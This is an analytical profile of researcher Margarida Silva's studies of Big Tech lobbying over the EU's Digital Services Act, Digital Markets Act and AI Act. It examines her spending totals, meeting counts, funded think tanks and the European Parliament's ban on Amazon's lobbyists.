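# Margarida Silva's research on Big Tech lobbying over EU digital and AI rules

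## Margarida Silva's career and the EU laws under study

Margarida Silva studies how the largest technology companies influence EU lawmaking and keep their hold on digital markets. She works at SOMO, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, a Dutch non-profit, and previously worked at Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog in Brussels. Most of her writing concerns Big Tech, meaning Google (owned by Alphabet), Amazon, Meta (formerly Facebook), Apple and Microsoft. She examines their role in the disputes over three EU laws: the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms; the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the conduct of the largest platforms; and the AI Act. Her early work measured corporate power by lobbying budgets and access to officials, and traced the think tanks and associations that companies fund. Her later work also examines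 how AI start-ups depend on a few suppliers of chips and computing power.

### Training and career

SOMO's staff page *Margarida Silva* lists a bachelor's degree in communication sciences, specialising in journalism, from the University of Porto and a master's in political communication from Goldsmiths, University of London. At Corporate Europe Observatory, she researched and campaigned against the influence of Big Tech and other industries on EU policy. Speaking to the press for the group in its *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021), she argued that the only goal of Big Tech's lobbying was to push back strict rules that could affect the companies' business model.

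Silva moved from Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, to SOMO in 2022. *Over 40 NGOs and trade unions demand transparency over DSA and DMA* (2022) quotes her in March as a researcher and campaigner for Corporate Europe Observatory. By September she was writing for SOMO, in *The EU should not give in to Amazon’s weak commitments*. Her subject widened with the move, from lobbying to the market power behind it. SOMO's article list *Big tech* has her byline on pieces about the pace of Big Tech's acquisitions, Meta's deal with the data-labelling company Scale AI, and AI data workers' employment terms.

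Silva's work on AI grew out of a fellowship from the European AI Fund, a philanthropic fund. According to the fund's page *Margarida Silva*, she applied "follow the money" techniques to the value chain of generative AI start-ups, meaning the chips, computing, data, labour and sales channels that a company needs to build and sell a model. She aimed to find the points where a Big Tech firm could cut off a smaller company. Çağrı Çavuş, who has a background in digital competition law, supported the project, along with SOMO colleagues who research complex corporate structures.

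### Research organisations that campaign

Both employers openly advocate for limits on corporate power. Corporate Europe Observatory investigates lobbying in Brussels and uses its findings to push for tighter rules. In February 2022 it coordinated an open letter from 40 organisations, reproduced in Statewatch's *EU* (2022), that asked the EU institutions to open their negotiations on the DSA and DMA to the public. SOMO investigates multinational companies across many industries and runs a free helpdesk for activists. Its *Challenging Big Tech* calls for breaking up Big Tech's monopoly power and for public investment in alternatives. On the social network Bluesky, Silva (2025) describes her job as researching Big Tech's power and campaigning to limit it.

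Corporate Europe Observatory gets its money from donations, including some from Open Society, the foundation network George Soros established. It takes no EU money because it investigates the EU, according to *Vulnerable By Design*, a commentary on its work. SOMO asks readers for contributions, which it says help it stay independent, and Silva's fellowship shows that philanthropic funds also support its staff. These details matter more for Silva than for most researchers because her own work treats a think tank's funding as evidence about its role in a debate.

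The campaigning is more relevant to some claims than to others. Anyone can check a total of declared lobbying budgets against the public record, but choosing which companies to count is a judgement, and so is the step from large budgets to a structural remedy, meaning a forced sale or break-up. SOMO's *Amazon’s European chokehold* makes that step explicit for Amazon and demands that authorities either regulate the company strictly as a public utility or separate its businesses.

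### The main works and their authors

Much of this research is joint work, and press contacts are easily mistaken for authors. The earliest major study is *The Lobby Network* (2021), which Silva wrote with Max Bank, Felix Duffy and Verena Leyendecker. Corporate Europe Observatory published it with LobbyControl, a similar German organisation. The study maps the companies and associations that lobby the EU on digital policy. *Platform lobbying*, a scholarly article on the DSA, cites it as part of its evidence that technology has become the biggest lobbying sector, but the citation does not independently verify the figures.

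Silva and Bank presented the study to a wider audience in Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* (2021). Two months later, Silva alone wrote *Facebook Files and ePrivacy lobbying expose the power of Big Tech* (2021) there. Social Europe's author page *Margarida Silva* lists a third article, on barring Amazon's lobbyists from the European Parliament, which she wrote with Bank, Oliver Roethig and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory.

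SOMO credits Silva with the report on Amazon's marketplace, which EuropaWire dates to June 2023. The Balanced Economy Project, an anti-monopoly group, was a partner on the report. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO published a separate profile of Amazon's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) named Silva as a contact for the profile, but this does not prove that she wrote it.

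Silva's first-year review of the DMA, *Digital Markets Act*, covers events up to July 2024. That October, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) publicised *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, a study by Silva, Vranken and Bank of who had attended the EU's public workshops on the DMA. The study now opens with a correction, because the European Commission had given the researchers incomplete records of which participants had declared their ties to the companies.

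*The real winners of the AI Race*, SOMO's report on AI start-ups by Silva (2025), dates from 7 July 2025. The European AI Fund's page gives July 2023, which cannot be right because the report cites the chip designer Nvidia's market value in June 2025.

The latest work, a series of eight articles on lobbying in six jurisdictions, has the most complicated authorship. SOMO's *The Big Tech Lobby Playbook* describes the method as interviews with academics, activists and lawyers, supplemented by official documents, leaked lobbying papers and media reports. The series defines lobbying as any activity meant to influence policy, including the use of proxies and the manipulation of facts. It extends the term "Big Tech" to companies that dominate a single market, such as Uber and OpenAI, but excludes Chinese firms on the grounds that they use a different playbook. It is intended for campaigners, trade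 unions, small businesses and journalists who want to resist the companies.

Silva wrote the series with Misa Norigami, who trained in international and human rights law, according to SOMO's staff page *Misa Norigami*. Silva has the byline on the India and Australia articles and on SOMO's *Brazil*. Norigami has it on the EU article (SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*), SOMO's *The United States*, and the closing piece about counter-strategies (SOMO's *Recoding the system*). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, credits the introduction, SOMO's *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook*, to Silva and Norigami (2026) in *SOMO alleges that Big Tech is distorting democracy and dismantling safeguards*. The authorship of SOMO's *Kenya* is unconfirmed. It lists both researchers as contacts, but so do the articles that only one of them wrote.

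| Date | Work | Subject | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | *The Lobby Network* | Tech lobbying of the EU | Bank, Duffy, Leyendecker and Silva |
| From September 2021 | Social Europe articles | Lobbying budgets; online privacy; Amazon's lobbyists | Silva and Bank; Silva alone; Silva, Vranken, Roethig and Bank |
| June 2023 | *Amazon’s European chokehold* | Amazon's power over independent sellers | Silva |
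| Second half of 2024 | *Digital Markets Act* | The law's first year | Silva |
| October 2024 | *Uncovering Big Tech’s hidden network* | Participants in the DMA workshops | Silva, Vranken and Bank |
| July 2025 | *The real winners of the AI Race* | Suppliers of 12 AI start-ups | Silva |
| February 2026 | Playbook: introduction | Strategies common to the cases | Silva and Norigami |
| 2026 | Playbook: India, Brazil, Australia | National case studies | Silva |
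| 2026 | Playbook: EU, United States, counter-strategies | Two case studies and the closing article | Norigami |
| 2026 | Playbook: Kenya | Platform and data workers | Unconfirmed |

### How an EU law is made, and where lobbyists get in

An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. Parliament and Council each settle their amendments, and both must adopt the same text before it becomes law. To agree on that text, a small group of negotiators from both institutions meets with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues. According to Silva's *Digital Services Act negotiations show the urgency to open up EU policy-making* (2022), more than 80 per cent of EU legislative procedures include trilogues,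 and in the great majority of cases the two institutions then adopt the result unchanged.

The DSA took a little over a year and a half to pass through these steps. According to Barata's *Is the DSA moving in the right direction?* (2022), written while the agreed text was still secret, the Commission proposed the law in mid-December 2020, Parliament adopted its amendments in January 2022, and the negotiators reached a deal on 23 April. Parliament gave its final approval on 5 July, according to Verfassungsblog's *The DSA fails to reign in the most harmful digital platform businesses* (2022).

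Lobbyists can intervene at each stage. While the Commission drafts a proposal, they seek meetings with commissioners and officials; once it is published, they turn to Parliament and the national governments. Bank and colleagues describe the lobbying over the DSA and DMA as following this path. Silva's 2021 article on ePrivacy, a proposed regulation against commercial surveillance online, shows how a company can exploit differences between the institutions. In internal documents, Amazon said it aimed to weaken Parliament's negotiating position towards the Council, which it considered more sympathetic to industry. The Council took four years to agree on a position, which Silva found full of loopholes that favoured industry. Google boasted in a memo that it had slowed the proposal down. Such documents are strong evidence of what the companies wanted but weaker evidence of what their lobbying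 achieved, since a policy team has its own reasons to claim success.

Silva criticises the trilogue stage most. The last political trilogue on the DSA ran for nearly 16 hours, and the public waited 53 days to learn exactly what the negotiators had decided. Officials refused requests for documents or answered them only after the talks had ended. Meanwhile, Google, Spotify and a music industry federation lobbied national governments with up-to-date knowledge of the discussions. Silva wants the institutions to publish positions and compromises during the talks.

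The Commission objected that too much disclosure could narrow the space for open discussion, slow the negotiations and increase lobbying pressure. Silva's evidence answers the last objection fairly well, because well-connected companies were lobbying with inside information despite the secrecy, which mainly disadvantaged everyone else. Her evidence is weaker against the first two objections. Negotiators may find it harder to make provisional concessions if they must publish each one, and we cannot tell from the DSA case how much harder it would be.

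The contest over a law continues after it is adopted, because the Commission still has to enforce it, technical bodies may have to fill in its details, and companies can challenge decisions in court.

### The three laws and the Transparency Register

The DSA sets out the duties of online services such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines on illegal content. It places further obligations on very large platforms, whose advertising and recommender systems (the algorithms that rank what each user sees) can create risks for society. The Commission's draft relied on audits and transparency. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, wanted to go further and phase out advertising based on pervasive tracking. This proposal became one of the main disputes over the law.

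The DMA addresses market power by regulating gatekeepers, companies that stand between businesses and their customers and are hard to avoid. Silva's review gives the example of Apple, which was able to charge developers 30 per cent on purchases because they need its App Store to reach iPhone users. Gatekeepers must open certain services to competitors and may not favour their own products or use data from their business customers to compete against them. They also need a user's consent before combining that user's data across services for advertising. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, and in extreme cases the Commission can impose structural remedies for systematic breaches.

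The Digital Markets Act entered into force on 1 November 2022 and applied from 2 May 2023, and gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024, according to Hausfeld's *The EU Digital Markets Act*, a law firm's guide. In September 2023 the Commission named six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It added Booking in May 2024. The first list covered 22 services but no cloud computing. Silva's review notes this omission, which matters for her later work on AI. *Two years of DMA* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reports that the Commission found the law "fit for purpose" in its first formal review, on 28 April 2026, while Parliament called for faster and stronger enforcement.

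The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, and the strictest apply to high-risk uses in areas such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The original proposal did not cover general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so lawmakers had to address them partway through the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen and delay parts of the Act.

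Information about lobbying over all three laws comes partly from the Transparency Register, the EU's public database in which organisations declare their lobbying budgets, staff and memberships. In 2022, Google declared spending at least six million euros on lobbying the EU. The figures are self-reported, and some groups that take part in EU debates do not appear in the register. Silva and colleagues found no entry for the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank with funding from Amazon and Meta, although it had reported spending $152,500 in Europe in 2022.

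## Lobbying measured by spending and access

For their 2021 study, Bank and colleagues had to decide which organisations in the Transparency Register belonged to the technology industry. Silva's early case against Big Tech's influence relies on their figures for lobbying spending and meetings.

### How the researchers built the total

In April 2021 the team searched the register for companies and groups that declared an interest in the digital economy, and found 1,277. The researchers repeated the search in May and June to pick up new entries and budgets. Many of the organisations had another main business, since a bank or an energy company may also follow digital policy. The researchers kept those that sell digital technology or services, such as hardware, software, telecommunications and online platforms. They excluded publishers, broadcasters and postal companies. They also excluded banks,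 consultancies, investment firms and holding companies, unless these had a special focus on the digital economy, as the consultancy Accenture does.

Because the search could miss relevant companies, the researchers checked their list against Forbes magazine's top 100 digital companies and the members of seven trade associations, and added the missing names. They included members of the five European associations even if those members had no register entry. The final list had 612 companies, groups and business associations.

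Organisations declare their spending as a range. The researchers took the lower end, so a budget of €100,000 to €199,999 counted as €100,000. They used the midpoint only for the lowest range, under €10,000. The budgets added up to more than €97 million a year.

The €97 million does not cover all 612 organisations. The researchers left out the budgets of 69 companies, such as Bayer, that work mainly in other sectors. The register had no entry for 84 organisations and no spending figure for 18 others. The total therefore comes from between 441 and 510 organisations, depending on how much these groups overlap. This makes the spending figure a conservative estimate. The count of 612 is less conservative because it includes some companies only as members of a trade association.

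Ten firms declared €32.75 million in lobbying spending, about a third of the overall total. Google declared €5.75 million, Facebook €5.5 million, Microsoft €5.25 million, Apple €3.5 million, Huawei €3 million and Amazon €2.75 million, while IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone declared €1.75 million each. (One passage of the study gives Facebook €5.55 million, but the chart and the ten-firm total match the lower figure.) Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon together spent €22.75 million, about three times the €7.3 million they spent in 2013. Three quarters of the companies had budgets under €200,000.

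### The comparison with other industries

Bank and colleagues call technology the EU's biggest lobbying sector by spending, ahead of pharmaceuticals, fossil fuels, finance and chemicals. Their figures support a narrower claim, because they calculated a sector-wide total only for technology and compared industries by their ten biggest spenders. Those ten spent €32.75 million in technology, €17.75 million in chemicals, €12 million in finance and €9.85 million in cars. A top-ten comparison favours an industry with a few giants over one that spreads its lobbying across many mid-sized firms and trade associations.

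A newer count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made without Silva, gives technology a much smaller lead over finance. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) includes companies and trade associations that declare at least €1 million a year. The 23 in technology declared €73 million, 9 per cent more than the €66.75 million declared by those in finance. In the top-ten comparison of 2021, technology had spent almost three times as much as finance.

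The same data cast some doubt on the original claim that technology spent the most. The technology group's budgets have grown by €26.74 million since 2020, which puts them at about €46 million in that year. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reports growth of 37 per cent for finance, which implies about €49 million in 2020. Finance may therefore have been slightly ahead shortly before the study came out. These figures do not give a full ranking for 2020, because they leave out organisations that were large then and have shrunk since. But the evidence that technology spends the most is stronger now than it was in 2021.

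### How reliable the declarations are

Bank and three colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone checks the self-reported figures, that lobbying of national governments on EU matters is often missing, and that some figures are one or two years old because organisations update their entries only once a year. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's earlier *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) reached its total of €21 million for the five US companies by adding Google's spending in 2018 to the others' spending in 2019. Bank and colleagues still consider the register the best source available.

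Amazon is the clearest test of the first weakness. In December 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory, SOMO and LobbyControl complained that the company had under-reported its lobbying budget. Amazon told SOMO that it regularly updated its entry in line with the guidelines. In October 2024 it raised its declared spending for the previous year from €2.75 million to €5 million, which meant its first declaration had left out 45 per cent of the corrected sum (Kroet 2024, *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M*).

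Register entries can also overstate spending. LobbyControl reports that a 2025 complaint about a wider set of organisations led to €47.7 million of changes in the register. Only €2.45 million of this was additional spending; the rest came from reduced or deleted entries. Taking the lower end of each range does not correct for a budget that is far too high. The researchers removed 16 implausibly large entries for the 2026 league, but the method of *The Lobby Network* does not include this step. The omission matters more for the €97 million total than for the ten leading firms, which are well-known lobbyists in Brussels.

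The gap in national data is also large. SOMO's *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying*, which SOMO's staff page credits to Silva, puts Amazon's spending in Germany and France at €3.6 million in 2022, more than its declared EU budget. Silva concludes that the company prioritises national lobbying. Amazon's later correction weakens that conclusion, because the EU budget it declared for 2022 may also have been too low. But she is right that nobody can fully map a company's national lobbying from public records. In Ireland, where Amazon has been very active, companies do not have to disclose a lobbying budget.

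### Spending since 2021

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have updated the total twice. Silva is not named as a researcher on either update. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) describes the same lower-end method and gives a total of €113 million. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, reports €151 million for October 2025, a rise of more than half in four years.

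| Count published | Organisations | Declared annual spending | Ten biggest spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 612 | €97 million | €32.75 million |
| September 2023 | 651 | €113 million | €40 million |
| October 2025 | 733 | €151 million | €49 million |

Spending rose partly because more organisations are listed. TechCentral.ie (2025) reports 733 organisations, a fifth more than in 2021. The newcomers include the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Average spending per organisation also grew by about 30 per cent, partly because of inflation.

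Better reporting can also make spending appear to grow. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reports that Amazon's budget rose by €4.2 million between the last two counts. Amazon's correction of €2.25 million could explain about half of this increase. Spending by the largest companies is still clearly rising. Between the 2021 count and 2025, Meta's budget grew from €5.5 million to €10 million and Apple's from €3.5 million to €7 million. Norigami's EU article for SOMO puts the five US companies' combined spending in 2025 at more than €35 million.

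### Who met the Commission

To measure access, Bank and colleagues used the Commission's published records of meetings. These cover only the top level: commissioners, their cabinets (personal staff) and directors-general, who head the departments. The researchers selected meetings by keyword, looking for the names and initials of the DSA and DMA, "platforms", "platform regulation" and competition policy in the context of digitalisation.

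Silva and her colleagues found 271 contacts between late 2019 and mid-2021. Of these, 132 were with companies and 70 with trade associations, together 75 per cent of the total. Another 52, or 19 per cent, were with NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions. The remaining 17 were with consultancies, think tanks, public bodies and others.

The selection omits meetings with officials below the top level, who do much of the drafting. It would also miss a meeting recorded only as "digital policy", and the term "platforms" could include a meeting on another subject.

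The 75 per cent figure covers business as a whole, and Big Tech's direct share was much smaller. Google had nine meetings, Facebook seven and Microsoft six. Amazon and Apple were not among the 15 most frequent participants, so neither can have had more than four. Together, the five companies accounted for at most 30 of the 271 meetings, or 11 per cent. Associations such as DigitalEurope, which had five meetings, also represented them. But the industry category includes Spotify, the publisher Schibsted and two associations of newspaper and magazine publishers, all of which could gain from rules that restrained the largest platforms. BEUC, the European consumer federation, had seven meetings, the same number as Facebook.

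Two cabinet members, Filomena Chirico and Werner Stengg, held 158 of the 271 meetings. They worked for Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the commissioners responsible for the two laws. Both told the researchers that they made an extra effort to include civil society, for instance by double-checking the positions of consumer organisations. A count of meetings cannot confirm or refute this, and it does not measure influence, since a consumer group may achieve more in one meeting than a company does in several. Finding out what the Commission conceded requires comparing the companies' demands with the texts of the laws.

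It is also unclear why industry had so many more meetings. Silva and Bank wrote in Social Europe that Big Tech's budgets "secure privileged access", which implies that money makes officials more willing to see a company. But large companies can also ask for more meetings, and the records do not include refused requests. Anyone could take part in a 2020 consultation on a forerunner of the DMA, yet companies and business associations sent 65 per cent of the replies, against about 12 per cent from NGOs, consumer organisations and unions. Unequal resources can therefore produce a wide gap even where officials do not choose whom to hear.

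The imbalance also exists outside digital policy. According to figures that LobbyControl cites from the news service Table.media, NGOs had 22 per cent of all meetings with commissioners' cabinets under Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission, close to their 19 per cent on the DSA and DMA. Their share has fallen to 16 per cent under her second Commission. The five workshops the Commission held while preparing its November 2025 changes to digital law provide stronger evidence of favoured access. Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

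The technology industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, and 437 people held badges for the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

### Silva's proposals

Silva and her co-authors called for a stronger register with more staff, which is the demand that later evidence supports best. Amazon corrected its figures only after outside groups complained, and the correction took ten months. The register is still voluntary, so its secretariat cannot fine an organisation for false data. LobbyControl now asks for a legally binding register with sanctions.

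Bank and colleagues also proposed that the Commission and Parliament limit lobby meetings as soon as these become unbalanced. This would be harder to apply because officials would have to decide what counts as balance, including whether Google and Spotify belong on the same side. A limit on top-level meetings could also shift lobbying to lower-level officials whose meetings nobody publishes. Bank and colleagues' milder proposal, that officials seek out small businesses, independent academics and civil society, avoids these problems but works only if such groups have people to send.

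Silva and her co-authors wanted stricter rules on the revolving door, the movement of staff between public office and the companies or lobby groups affected by its decisions. They proposed an independent ethics committee to investigate cases and impose sanctions. One of their examples is Eline Chivot, who left the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with Big Tech funding, to advise the European People's Party on digital policy while Andreas Schwab, a member of that party, was leading Parliament's work on the DMA. The case illustrates a conflict-of-interest risk, but it is not evidence that her move changed the law.

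Silva does not expect access rules to be enough. In her article on Amazon for SOMO, she takes up the economist Jan Eeckhout's description of a cycle in which companies with market power can afford to lobby and use lobbying to protect that power. She therefore also supports merger control and break-ups. But lobbying is cheap for companies of this size. Amazon was worth about $1.49 trillion when she wrote, and a company a tenth as large could easily pay the same lobbyists. A break-up might change what the successor companies want from lawmakers, but it would not by itself make lobbying unaffordable for them.

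### The ban on Amazon's lobbyists

In early 2024 Silva supported a request by the European Parliament's employment committee to withdraw Amazon's access badges. The committee wanted to question Amazon about conditions in its warehouses, but the company had refused to testify in 2021, cancelled a visit by members of Parliament to its German and Polish warehouses planned for December 2023, and declined another hearing in January 2024. In Social Europe's *Amazon* (2024), Silva and her co-authors pointed out that the company still had nine meetings with members that January, one of them the day after the hearing. They argued that a company that avoids Parliament's questions should lose its privileged access to the building. More than 30 trade unions and civil society groups also supported the committee's request.

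Parliament revoked the badges of Amazon's 14 registered lobbyists on 27 February. Amazon said it was "very disappointed" and wanted to "engage constructively with policymakers", according to TechRadar's *Amazon lobbyists to be barred from European parliament*. Its lobbyists could still enter if someone signed them in as visitors, Computer Weekly reported. The non-profit The Good Lobby predicted in *Amazon lobbyists banned from the European Parliament* (2024) that the decision would not hamper the company's lobbying capacity.

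In a statement published by Corporate Europe Observatory in March 2024, Silva also urged members and their staff not to give Amazon's lobbyists and intermediaries access by other means. Intermediaries mattered because Amazon had hired 13 lobby firms in 2022 and spent 77 per cent of its declared budget on them. SOMO also signed LobbyControl's open letter, *Offener Brief fuer einen umfassenden und konsequenten Entzug der Hausausweise von Amazon*, which asked members to refuse meetings outside the building too. The signatories wanted the measures to stay in place until Amazon attended a hearing and accepted a visit to its warehouses.

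The dispute lasted two years. *EU Parliament snubs Amazon from hearing over representative dispute* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Amazon was absent from another hearing in June 2025 after a row over who should represent it. Parliament then extended the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon's European Parliament lobbying ban extended*. Amazon took part in a hearing on 28 January 2026. By early March, Parliament had begun the procedure to restore the company's badges, according to Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026).

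Members of Parliament have also visited Amazon's warehouses. The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* describes the report they presented in November 2026. Workers told the delegation that opaque algorithms kept raising their performance targets, while management denied monitoring individual employees.

Amazon eventually appeared, which suggests that losing the badges put some pressure on the company. Despite the ban, its declared EU lobbying budget rose from €5 million for 2023 to €9 million in the 2026 league.

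## Influence through funded groups, and the fight over the DSA and DMA

Bank and colleagues also traced the think tanks, consultancies and small-business associations that Big Tech funds, because a company's lobbying budget doesn't show which other groups in a debate depend on its money. They argue that companies pay these groups, the groups repeat the companies' arguments, policymakers take this for independent support, and the law ends up weaker. There is strong evidence of the payments, but much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

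### Who receives the money

The 2021 study identifies 14 think tanks and policy groups with close ties to Big Tech. These groups declared €2.29 million in lobbying spending, though only part of this concerned digital policy. The study also links Google alone to 19 think tanks, without explaining the difference.

Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook added many of these ties to their Transparency Register entries only after Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaigned for disclosure in 2020. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, named nine of the ten biggest technology lobbyists as members or project participants, but six of the nine still did not declare the link. The Center for Data Innovation listed its funders only after the two watchdogs publicly questioned its relationship with Big Tech. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation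 (ITIF), a US think tank supported by all five Big Tech companies.

### Google's plan and the three narratives

A Google strategy paper on the DSA and DMA leaked in October 2020, two months before the Commission proposed the laws. Google wanted to "reset the political narrative" by shifting attention from itself to the harm regulation might do to consumers and businesses. It planned to mobilise academics, think tanks and transatlantic allies, and listed think tank publications as key moments in the campaign. The paper is the best evidence in the study because it shows what Google wanted from these groups, though not whether they knew of the plan or agreed to it.

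Bank and colleagues identify three narratives that the companies and their allies repeated. One is that the digital world's problems can't be solved without Big Tech, so it should help shape the rules. During the DMA debate, Google, Facebook and Apple all argued against uniform obligations, and Apple asked for more dialogue between regulators and gatekeepers. The researchers object that case-by-case treatment would defeat the law's purpose, which is to set clear rules in advance.

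The second narrative is that regulation threatens small firms and consumers. In September 2020 Google ran a campaign with HDE, a German retail association, that portrayed Google as a supporter of local shops. The third narrative is that strict rules will make Europe fall behind China. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, combined all three in a May 2021 article.

The companies' argument can be partly true even though it serves their interests, because many small firms find customers through large platforms and a badly designed rule could hurt them. The dispute is therefore also about the quality of the evidence the companies paid for.

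### Commissioned studies

The weakest of these studies came from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank. With funding from Google, it estimated that the new rules would cost the EU economy about €85 billion. The Commission had not yet published its proposals, so ECIPE could not know what the rules would be. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, called the report "ridiculous". Its author still spoke that November at a Google-sponsored debate on the DMA. The Wilfried Martens Centre, the think tank of the European People's Party, hosted the debate, and no consumer organisation was on the panel.

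Economic consultancies produced more technical work. In May 2021 Compass Lexecon, a subsidiary of the lobbying firm FTI Consulting, published a study for Google that criticised the DMA. The next day a Compass Lexecon speaker presented the critique at an event that Google sponsored at the European Policy Centre, another think tank. A member of the European Parliament and a Portuguese member of the Council's competition working party took part while their institutions were examining the proposal. Compass Lexecon was not in the Transparency Register.

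Oxera, a consultancy that was also missing from the register, wrote two reports on the DMA for Amazon and one for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. In all three, it warned of damage to innovation or growth. Oxera told SOMO that its conclusions were its own and that it does not consider its "evidence-based analysis" to be lobbying. Both consultancies also employed former officials of the Commission's competition department. Their expertise makes the consultancies' work more useful to officials, but also makes it harder to see that a consultant is speaking for a client.

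### Groups that speak for small firms

Big Tech also funds associations that claim to represent small companies. When such a group poses as an independent voice, critics call the practice astroturfing. Bank and colleagues' main example is Allied for Startups, whose funders included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple. It favoured self-regulation in the DSA and argued that start-ups need the big platforms to grow. Google's leaked paper mentions the group's work on the DSA. Allied for Startups told SOMO that sponsors do not influence its positions and that its funding reflects how much start-ups depend on US investors and technology companies.

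ACT | The App Association, which describes itself as a trade association for small and medium-sized technology firms, gets most of its money from Apple. Former employees told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant part in shaping ACT's positions. ACT denies this and said a former employee had been paid to make false accusations, but SOMO points out that Bloomberg's article refers to four.

The evidence against the Connected Commerce Council (3C) is firmer. Just before crucial votes on the DMA, it sent members of Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran 3C, and Google paid for its EU work. 3C replied that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website and helps small businesses engage with policymakers, which does not explain the signatures.

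These groups can also appear at the same event. In May 2021 the European Policy Centre held a discussion with Apple on what the DMA would mean for small firms. The programme listed no speaker from Apple, but it included Allied for Startups, ACT and Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy that was also doing research for Google. The event was closed to non-members, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not get in.

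### Whether the money decides the conclusions

ITIF called SOMO's criticism an ad hominem attack. It said that it would have reached the same conclusions without corporate funding and that it has criticised large technology companies. In SOMO's EU article, Norigami answers that companies fund groups whose analysis mostly supports their positions. This is plausible and does not require anyone to be dishonest, but it makes the charge milder, since the money would then help spread existing opinions without changing them.

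Some of the evidence in the 2021 study supports the same conclusion. Bruegel, a think tank with several Big Tech funders, published what Bank and colleagues call a relatively moderate analysis of the DMA and asked for stricter merger control. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) had links to eight of the ten biggest technology lobbyists, but its study of the law was "rather balanced". Bank and colleagues still see a conflict of interest that could affect a think tank's work over time. They do not show that it does, which would require comparing funded and unfunded think tanks on the same law.

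They also do not show that policymakers mistook the groups for independent ones. Tarrant and Cowen argue in *The Limited Success of Big Tech Lobbying in the EU* that funded associations and think tanks gave material to politicians who already supported Big Tech, but probably pushed undecided ones away. They base this partly on a poll of Brussels insiders that they call unscientific, and Cowen is also a lawyer for opponents of Big Tech. Neither side has good evidence of what officials believed.

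Companies also lobby governments directly. Estonia's justice ministry, which drafted the country's position on the DMA, held seven lobby meetings on the law, six of them with Google, Amazon, Facebook or Apple. Apple had three, including one with the minister. The ministry said nobody took minutes. In its emails, Apple welcomed the law's aims but objected to almost every part of it. It warned that letting users install apps from outside its App Store could create cybersecurity and foreign policy risks. It also tried to find out which points Estonia would raise in the Council, information that was not public.

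### Whether the lobbying weakened the laws

Both laws passed in 2022. Tarrant and Cowen conclude that Big Tech failed to water down the main parts of the DMA because the companies were in a weak position in Brussels. Lobbyists there gain influence by supplying technical information that officials trust, but the insiders in the poll thought EU institutions viewed Big Tech only slightly more favourably than tobacco companies. Many European businesses feared the platforms and would not vouch for them. Bank and colleagues' own findings support this, since hotels and smaller online retailers were lobbying for strict rules.

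SOMO considers the lobbying more successful, and its main example is surveillance advertising, which uses people's online activity to personalise ads. Civil society groups and some members of Parliament wanted the DSA to ban it. Google and several groups with Big Tech funding or members argued that such ads help small businesses. Copenhagen Economics, working for Google, estimated that restrictions could cost the EU €76 billion to €106 billion a year. Parliament and Council did not adopt a full ban.

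Norigami's article attributes this to policymakers' fear of seeming hostile to small firms or innovation. The explanation fits the campaign, but the evidence for it is thin. The article's interviewees on the DSA and DMA were an unnamed policy officer from civil society and Max Bank, so it does not independently confirm the 2021 study. The Commission's draft had not included a ban, so the lobbying may have helped to block an addition to the law, which is easier than removing a provision already in the text.

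SOMO points to exceptions to the DMA's rule that gatekeepers must open their app stores. Silva writes in her review that Apple had lobbied for safety exceptions and "partially succeeded". This is stronger evidence because the concession matches a specific demand. But Apple lobbied governments directly for it, so it does not show that the funded groups were responsible.

### The claim about structural separation

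SOMO's EU article also lists a concession that the DMA does not support, namely that lawmakers removed structural separation (the forced splitting of a company's businesses) as a possible remedy for breaking the law. Article 18, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 16 - 19)*, allows the Commission to impose "any behavioural or structural remedies" that are proportionate and necessary after systematic breaches. Silva's review describes this power correctly.

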